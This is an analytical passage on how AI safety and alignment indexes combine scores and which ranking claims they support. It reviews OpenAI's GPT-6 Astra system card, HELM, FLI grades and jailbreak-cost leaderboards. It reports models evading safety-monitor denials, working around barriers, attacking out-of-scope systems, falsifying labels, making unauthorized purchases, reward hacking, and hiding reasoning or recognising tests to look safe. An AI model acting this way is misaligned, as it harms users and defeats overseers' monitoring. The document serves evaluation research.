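The top-ranked model's score also tends to be too high, because a model is more likely to come first when chance errors raise its score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this bias on 14 benchmarks, with corrections to the top score ranging from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The top composite score has the same bias, which is probably larger when many models are nearly tied.

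### Dominance and the range of weights

The strongest result a tester can report is dominance, where one model is at least as good as another on every component. Among the five models from EuroSafeAI, dominance determines the order of eight of the ten pairs. For instance, Sonnet 4.6 dominates each of the other four on the three components. The order depends on the weights only for Opus 4.6 versus GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 versus GPT-5.4.

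Dominance can disappear when scores are updated. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies' safety practices, Anthropic's grade matched or beat OpenAI's in all six domains. By July 2026, Anthropic led in five domains but OpenAI led in risk assessment, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

For pairs without dominance, a tester can report the share of possible weightings under which each model leads. With fixed anchors, A leads B by 0.060 on safety and trails by 0.050 on preference and 0.044 on the rubric. If the weights *w<sub>s</sub>*, *w<sub>p</sub>* and *w<sub>r</sub>* are never negative and add up to 1, A has the higher weighted average when

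$$0.060\,w_s > 0.050\,w_p + 0.044\,w_r$$

Each possible weighting of the three components is a point in a triangle. At each corner, one component has all the weight, and along each edge, two components share it. A leads in the part of the triangle nearest the safety corner.

1. On the edge between safety and preference, A leads when safety has more than 0.050/0.110 = 45.5% of the weight. That is 54.5% of the edge, measured from the safety corner.
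2. On the edge between safety and the rubric, A leads when safety has more than 0.04444/0.10444 = 42.6% of the weight (the rubric gap is 0.04444 before rounding), which is 57.4% of the edge.
3. The boundary between these two points is a straight line, so it cuts off a smaller triangle at the safety corner. Its share of the whole area is 0.545 × 0.574 = 0.313.

A therefore leads B under about 31% of weightings, and B leads under the other 69%. When C is included, B comes first under 58% of weightings, A under 31% and C under 11%.

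The same reasoning works with more components. If one model leads on a single component by *a* and trails on each of the others by *b<sub>i</sub>*, its share of the weightings is

$$\prod_i \frac{a}{a + b_i}$$

In the table of image safety methods, UCE beats RECE only on adherence to the prompt, by 0.004, and trails by 0.012, 0.015 and 0.038 on the other components. UCE therefore has the higher arithmetic mean under 4/16 × 4/19 × 4/42, or about 0.5%, of weightings. RECE leads under the other 99.5%, although it doesn't dominate UCE, so a dispute about weights would rarely change their ranking. When each model leads on several components, the formula doesn't apply, but a program can estimate the shares by drawing thousands of random weightings.

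These percentages are shares of the possible weightings, not probabilities that one model is better. Every weighting counts equally, including those that give nearly all the weight to one component. If every component must have at least 20% of the weight, A's share falls from 31% to 16%. The shares also depend on the anchors. If the safety scale starts at 50% instead of 0%, A's share rises from 31% to 52%.

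Reporting where the ranking changes is often more useful. With the original anchors, A leads B whenever safety has more than 45.5% of the weight and trails whenever it has less than 42.6%. Starting from equal weights, shifting about ten percentage points from preference to safety puts A ahead. Huang reports a similar switching point for the cost of customer service agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the best success rate of four systems, but the cheaper o4-mini becomes the better choice once a buyer values saving one dollar per conversation more than about five percentage points of success. A buyer can compare that number with a budget much more easily than they could compare an abstract weight.

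### The handbook's sensitivity tests

Weights are only one of the choices that go into a composite. The OECD and European Commission handbook recommends listing all of them, including which components to use, how to fill in missing scores, how to normalize, how to weight and which formula to apply. For each choice, the builder specifies the options that a reasonable person might select. A program then draws random combinations of options and recomputes the ranking each time. This is called uncertainty analysis, and it gives a range of ranks for each model instead of a single rank. One summary is the average shift in rank across *n* models,

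$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \left| \text{rank}_{\text{published}}(m) - \text{rank}_{\text{new}}(m) \right|$$

Like a correlation, this average can hide a change of winner, so it should accompany the range of ranks.

Sensitivity analysis then measures how much of the variation comes from each choice, alone and in combination with the others. The table shows which of A, B and C ranks first under six combinations of safety anchor and formula. The other anchors are the same as before, and all weights are equal.

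| Lower anchor for safety | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Worst component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | B | B | B |
| 50% | A | A | B |

Switching between the arithmetic and geometric means never changes the winner, but moving the anchor changes it under both. A developer deciding between A and B should therefore spend time on choosing the anchor rather than the mean.

The table also shows why the handbook's method varies the choices together. Suppose the published index uses an anchor of 0% and ranks by the worst component. Changing only the anchor or only the formula leaves B first, but changing both can put A first. Many robustness checks would miss this because they vary one choice at a time. For example, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, use a composite to rank 158 benchmarks by how useful they still are. At least nine of the top ten benchmarks stayed in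 the top ten when they varied the score gap that counts as a real difference, and also when they separately varied how they measured the spread of scores. These checks are reassuring about each choice alone, but they can't reveal a reversal that requires changing both.

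## Published alignment indexes and the comparisons they support

Recalculating an index under different aggregation rules requires component scores, which publishers don't always release. Without them, readers can still check the components and their scales, what determines the index's unit, who chose the weights, and what the publisher claims. From these, readers can tell whether the scores can be used to rank models, compare the gaps between them, report differences in points, or calculate ratios.

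### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026, with five evaluations. Four come from public benchmarks, including OR-Bench, and the fifth is the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under adversarial prompting. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, which industry partners helped identify. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. This version also leaves out sycophancy and deception. The index therefore measures safety only in a narrow sense, and a high score is not evidence that a model is honest.

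The two components are the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, *R*, and the share of harmless requests that it answers, *C*. Both are percentages with a clear meaning, and the harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones. A model that refuses to discuss a whole topic therefore loses on one rate what it gains on the other. Artificial Analysis combines the two with a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives refusals priority because of the nature of the harms. If the mean is arithmetic and refusals have the weight *w*, the score is

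$$S = wR + (1 - w)C$$

with *w* above 0.5. A gain of one percentage point in refusals then offsets a loss of *w*/(1 − *w*) points in compliance. The table shows how three invented models would score under different weights. The balanced model gets 90% on both rates, and the cautious one refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones.

| Weight on refusals | Compliance points that offset one refusal point | Balanced model | Cautious model | Model that refuses everything |
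|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 75.0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 90.0 | 96.1 | 90.0 |

The cautious model takes the lead once the weight exceeds about 0.69. At 0.90, the model that refuses everything ties with the balanced one, although Artificial Analysis included compliance to stop such a model from coming first. A weighted harmonic mean would give the model that refuses everything a score of zero. With a weight of 0.75, it would also put the balanced model ahead of the cautious one, by 90.0 to 89.7. Readers therefore need both the weight and the formula to interpret a ranking.

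Any weight also implies a judgment about severity. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a weight of 0.75 implies that one harmful answer is about 3,000 times as bad as one needless refusal, because the harmful rate counts three times as much and harmless requests are 999 times as common. If one request in 100 is harmful, the figure falls to about 300. A bank and a school could reasonably disagree about these numbers, and each could recompute the score from the two rates.

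Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests or answers). This is meant to simulate what a motivated person could do, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifier out. That seems right for judging the risk of misuse. But a proprietary model's score can reflect its developer's filters as well as its training, so the index doesn't show which model would refuse more without filters. The index could also mislead a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind a classifier, because the model's score would understate the safety of the whole product. Artificial Analysis also charts the open-weight models separately, and those are all tested under the same conditions.

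At its chosen weight, the index supports ranking models and comparing the gaps between their scores, but not taking ratios of scores. If *w* is the weight on refusing harmful requests, a model that answered every request, harmful or harmless, would score 1 − *w*, or 25 out of 100 when *w* is 0.75. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean a model is twice as safe as one that scores 25.

### HELM Safety and the Risk Index

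Kaiyom and colleagues built HELM Safety in 2024 largely to fill gaps in the published results. Of the 24 models they covered, 16 had no complete, up-to-date result on any of the five benchmarks they chose, and no model had one on more than three. They ran every model on all five, so HELM's comparisons aren't skewed by developers publishing only their best results. This is the strongest reason to trust them over a table assembled from company announcements.

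The average weights the five benchmarks equally, but this gives the risks they cover very unequal weight. Violence appears in four benchmarks, discrimination in three, and fraud, deception, harassment and sexual content in two each. Individual prompts also have unequal weight. SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 prompts, so one response that changes from fully safe to fully unsafe lowers the average by 0.2 percentage points. BBQ, the bias benchmark, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions, so each one affects the average far less. A one-point gain on BBQ offsets a one-point loss on SimpleSafetyTests, a trade few people would choose deliberately because SimpleSafetyTests tests requests that almost anyone would call harmful.

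The leaderboard has since grown to 81 models, and its components have become less informative. Stanford AIMS Lab marks both XSTest and HarmBench as saturated, although Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench still separated the models. One model got the same result on all 400 HarmBench items, so a Rasch model can't assign it a finite score or estimate how far it is from the others.

HELM's component scores also differ from scores with the same names elsewhere. Kaiyom and colleagues selected HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaking techniques work, and the original benchmark applies 16 attack methods to each request. HELM's leaderboard uses direct requests instead, so a model can score well and still be easy to jailbreak. HELM also grades the responses with its own classifier. For XSTest, the original researchers sorted responses into four ordered levels, whereas the HELM data record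 only whether each response is correct.

HELM Safety can distinguish models whose scores are far apart, but it can't determine the order of the top models. Its component scores support more precise claims than its average does, since a three-point gain in the average could come from better answers to bias questions, more refusals of harmful requests, or fewer needless refusals.

The Center for AI Safety also runs every model itself, which makes its Risk Index a fair comparison on its six tests. One of them measures whether models refuse questions about virology. As with HELM, the average gives a point on each test equal weight, although answering a virology question may do far more harm than a failure on another test. On the index's scale from 0 to 100, a score of 20 would mean half the risk of 40 only if each test counted failures in proportion to the harm they cause.

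### Expert grades for companies

In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute grades companies rather than models. Outside experts judge each company in six domains, including risk assessment and information sharing. The letter grades for three companies in the December 2025 edition show which comparisons such grades can support.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
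| Risk assessment | B | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | C− | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | D | D |
| Governance and accountability | B− | C+ | C− |
| Information sharing | A− | B | C |
| Overall | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |

In this edition, Anthropic's grades were at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain and higher in at least one, so its lead did not depend on the weights or on how letter grades were converted to numbers. The order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind does depend on the weights, because Google DeepMind did better on current harms. With the usual US grade points (a B is 3.0 and a C+ is 2.3) and equal weights for the other domains, Google DeepMind would overtake OpenAI only if current harms had more than about 60% of the total weight.

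The overall letter grades are a poor guide to the gaps between companies' scores. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ although their scores differed by 0.36, while DeepSeek (1.02) received a D and Alibaba Cloud (0.98) a D−, a difference of only 0.04. The letters appear to round down, since a score of 2.67 received a C+ although it is closer to a B−. The numerical scores avoid these jumps but rest on the assumption that the grades are equally spaced.

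Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that seven experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition. OpenAI led in risk assessment this time, so Anthropic's position above it now depends on the weights, though probably only slightly. Krishan also reports that the panel singled Anthropic out for "questionable military engagements". A reader who considers those engagements disqualifying would want a threshold, which an average can't provide.

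The Future of Life Institute's grades show which companies the panel judged to have better practices as of June 3, 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after that date. The grades are based on what companies disclose and do, and the institute warns that at three of them, including OpenAI, stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The grades therefore can't show which company's model a buyer should trust, and they don't support Krishan's description of the top company as "the safest AI company in the world".

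### OpenAI's claim that Astra is "better aligned"

OpenAI combined many results into its verdict on GPT-6 Astra without using a formula. The table lists the main results from the system card that compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Every figure is a failure rate, so lower is better.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied commands | Trying to get around a safety monitor's denial | 5% | 0% |
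| Warnings | Working around a barrier instead of respecting it | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot in hard cybersecurity tasks | Attacking systems outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board for agents | Following unauthorized instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Workplace tasks | Misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Workplace tasks with a confirmation policy | Same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
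| Apollo Research's data-labeling task | Falsifying labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Flag for severe misaligned behavior | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra has the best score in every row. It also made misleading statements about its coding work a quarter as often as Sol, and when a search tool was unavailable, it failed to say so a tenth as often. This is close to dominance, but OpenAI reports two exceptions. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, and its written reasoning is harder to monitor. An overall verdict in Astra's favor therefore still requires judging that the improvements matter more than these two setbacks.

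The results don't support a claim about how much better aligned Astra is. Sol failed about twice, ten times or more than 200 times as often as Astra, depending on the test. Even on the workplace tasks alone, Sol had 5.5 times as many misaligned outcomes as Astra without the confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask for approval, and 2.7 times as many with it. The second figure is more relevant to users because the policy is on by default. Astra's lead also depends on which model it is compared with. GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in Sol's generation, had a misaligned outcome rate of 5.7% with the policy, so Astra leads it by less than it leads Sol.

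An equal-weight average of the table would also give the wrong emphasis, because the simulation would have almost no effect on it. The simulation is the only test based on OpenAI employees' past coding tasks, but its gap is 0.07 percentage points, compared with 55.4 on the honeypot test, for which OpenAI picked the hardest tasks.

### How solid the simulation result is

For the simulation, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks, had each model write a new final turn, and used a monitor to grade any misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received a 4, which means behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

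This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so "roughly half" is a fair but imprecise estimate. Lower-severity flags fell less, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%.

A more serious concern is that the monitor judges the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Some of the reduction in detected misalignment could therefore come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. This can't explain the whole pattern, because other tests, such as those for attacks on the honeypot and unauthorized purchases, depend on what the models did. But it weakens the result closest to ordinary use.

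Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded all tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. The difference therefore doesn't seem to depend on awareness that the models expressed in their reasoning, but this check can't exclude tasks where a model recognized the test without writing that down.

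### What zero failures can show

OpenAI's description of Astra as "better aligned" suggests that it would behave better in situations nobody tested, which is a broader claim than that it scored better on these tests. A model that had merely learned to recognize when it would be caught could also score zero on all of them, so a sudden drop from 55% to 0% is harder to interpret than a moderate decline across many ordinary tasks.

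OpenAI partly accepted this in a clarification on September 9, 2026, six days after it published the card. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and explained how each test relates to training. OpenAI built the tests of denied commands and warnings after Astra finished training, so Astra can't have trained on them. It designed the honeypot test after an incident in which its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra's training penalized cheating in general but did not include similar honeypots. This makes the results useful evidence that good behavior carried over to new tests, but Astra could still have recognized them as tests.

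Apollo Research, an outside tester that studies deception by AI models, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. The UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task's scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute couldn't tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra noticing that the targets were simulated. Still, a suite that included both this test and OpenAI's honeypot would have shown a failure rate of 12% on the first and 0% on the second for similar kinds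 of misconduct, so OpenAI's zero depends heavily on which test it ran.

Knowing it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six behaved worse in OpenAI's evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced wrong ideas about what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's objective changed its results substantially, and the right and wrong objectives had opposite effects.

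This matters for rankings because the error differs from model to model. Two models that are equally safe in practice could get very different scores if one misreads the purpose of the tests. If Astra understands evaluations better than Sol, that could explain some of its lead. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap directly, which would let it check whether this is the case.

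### "The most aligned model in the world"

OpenAI made a much larger claim in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, which calls the model "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* repeated the claim for business customers. The announcement also uses the more modest phrase "our most aligned model". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used similar wording in an interview, calling Astra the company's "most aligned model ever", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

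These claims need different evidence. "Better aligned than Sol" requires comparing two models, which the system card does. "Our most aligned model" requires results for the company's other models too, and the card covers several of them on some tests. "The most aligned in the world" requires results for models from Anthropic, Google and other developers on the same tests under the same conditions. The card's alignment comparisons are only between OpenAI's own models, so they don't support this claim, even as a ranking. Astra's figures are not directly comparable with those in Anthropic's system cards because the two companies use different scenarios, judges and definitions of misaligned behavior.

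OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for bad behavior. It also discusses where each method falls short. It begins by stating that OpenAI cannot claim progress in alignment without measuring it. That is true, but measuring progress means comparing a company's own models over time, which can be possible even if ranking every model in the world isn't.

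In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), the research organization Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). The review could show whether the individual tests deserve trust, but buyers would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

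### Anthropic's audit grades

Anthropic publishes a number for overall misaligned behavior, which is the mean of the judge model's grades in the behavioral audit described in the first section. What a given score means depends on the scenarios and the judge. The judge combines different kinds of misconduct without an explicit formula, so nobody can inspect or change the weights.

As with other rubric grades, the mean can also hide rare severe failures. Suppose the judge grades 4,100 sessions from 1 for no misaligned behavior to 10 for the worst. A model that gets a 10 in 41 sessions (1%) and a 1 in the rest has a mean of 1.09. So does a model that gets a 2 in 369 sessions (9%) and a 1 in the rest. Most people would much prefer the second model, which showed only faint signs of trouble, to the first, which sometimes behaved terribly. The share of sessions above a stated grade would distinguish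 the two models, and it would also support ratios, such as one model's share being twice another's.

Anthropic mostly uses the grades with restraint. For example, it reported the slight regression from Claude Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1. Readers can use the grades to rank models tested on the same scenarios and scored by the same judge, as long as they accept that the steps between grades are equal. Whether the regression is "slight" depends on which sessions caused it.

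### Separate results in natural units

Some testers avoid the problem of weights by reporting each hazard separately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, has 17 benchmarks and a report for each of 78 models. It measures safeguards against chemical and biological misuse by the chance that they fail within one attempt, and reward hacking by the share of runs in which an agent cheated. A November 2026 report on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon gives 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical misuse.

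Since these are shares of a stated kind of event, ratios are meaningful. Gemini's chemical safeguards failed about four times as often as Astra's in a single attempt. Repeated attempts narrow this ratio, so the number of attempts is part of the unit. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed 44% of the time against Gemini and 13% against Astra, a ratio of 3.4. OpenAI's system card gives the number of attempts for another Gray Swan result, on hidden instructions in material that an agent reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

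Even the result for a single hazard can be an average. Gray Swan's reward hacking figure is the mean of 25 scenarios. Gemini's 8.0% could mean that it cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The average is still easy to defend because every scenario measures the same kind of misconduct. But it gives the 25 scenarios equal weight, so a company whose work resembles one of them should look at that scenario's result separately.

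The tracker does not average its results into one score, so readers must weigh them and make the final choice themselves. This is inconvenient for a buyer with 17 results to consider, but it lets the buyer see each trade-off. An overall average would also require filling in missing scores, since 54 models have results on the two misuse benchmarks and only 20 have results on reward hacking.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organization FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to reliably obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Dollars have a true zero and a unit that doesn't depend on the models tested, so a model that cost $2,000 to defeat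 would be ten times as expensive to attack as one that cost $200.

However, when a model's safeguards hold, the test gives only a minimum cost for breaking them. The results therefore show that Fable 5 and Sol cost more to attack than the other two models, but not how many times more, or which of the two costs more. These costs also fall as attackers improve, so a result from July 2026 may already be out of date. The cost of an attack measures only resistance to deliberate misuse, not whether a model would, for example, delete a user's files on its own initiative.

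FAR.AI's subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", also shows why an average would be wrong here. Suppose two models cost $300 to defeat and two cost $100,000. The average is $50,150, but an attacker who can choose any of the four will look for the cheapest and pay $300. The minimum is therefore the right summary of the public's exposure. Accordingly, FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard based on defenses that some developers already use.

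### Verdicts

The table gives the strongest reasonable version of each kind of claim.

| Index or claim | A ranks above B | A's lead over B exceeds B's lead over C | A improved by a stated amount | A is twice as safe as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Yes, at its chosen weight and for the kind of access tested | Yes, at its chosen weight | Yes, but the two separate rates are clearer | No |
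| HELM Safety average | Only when the gap is large | Only if a point counts equally on all five benchmarks | Clear for each benchmark, not for the average | No |
| Center for AI Safety Risk Index | Yes, if the six tests deserve equal weight | Only on the same condition | Clear for each test, not for the average | No |
| Future of Life Institute grades | Yes for Anthropic over OpenAI in 2025; many other pairs depend on weights | Only if the steps between grades are equal | No | No |
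| OpenAI: "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Yes on most of the reported tests, but not on credential searches or monitorability | No | Yes, one test at a time | Only for a named count, such as severe flags |
| OpenAI: most aligned model "in the world" | No, because it requires other developers' results on the same tests | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's mean audit grade | Yes, with the same scenarios and judge, if the steps are equal | Only if the steps are equal | No, because the unit depends on the scenarios | No |
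| Gray Swan hazard results | Yes, for each hazard | Yes, for each hazard | Yes, in percentage points | Yes, for failures on one hazard and a stated number of attempts |
| FAR.AI cost of attack | Yes, except between models that held | Only among models with a measured cost | Yes, in dollars | Only as a ratio of costs, and only among models with a measured cost |
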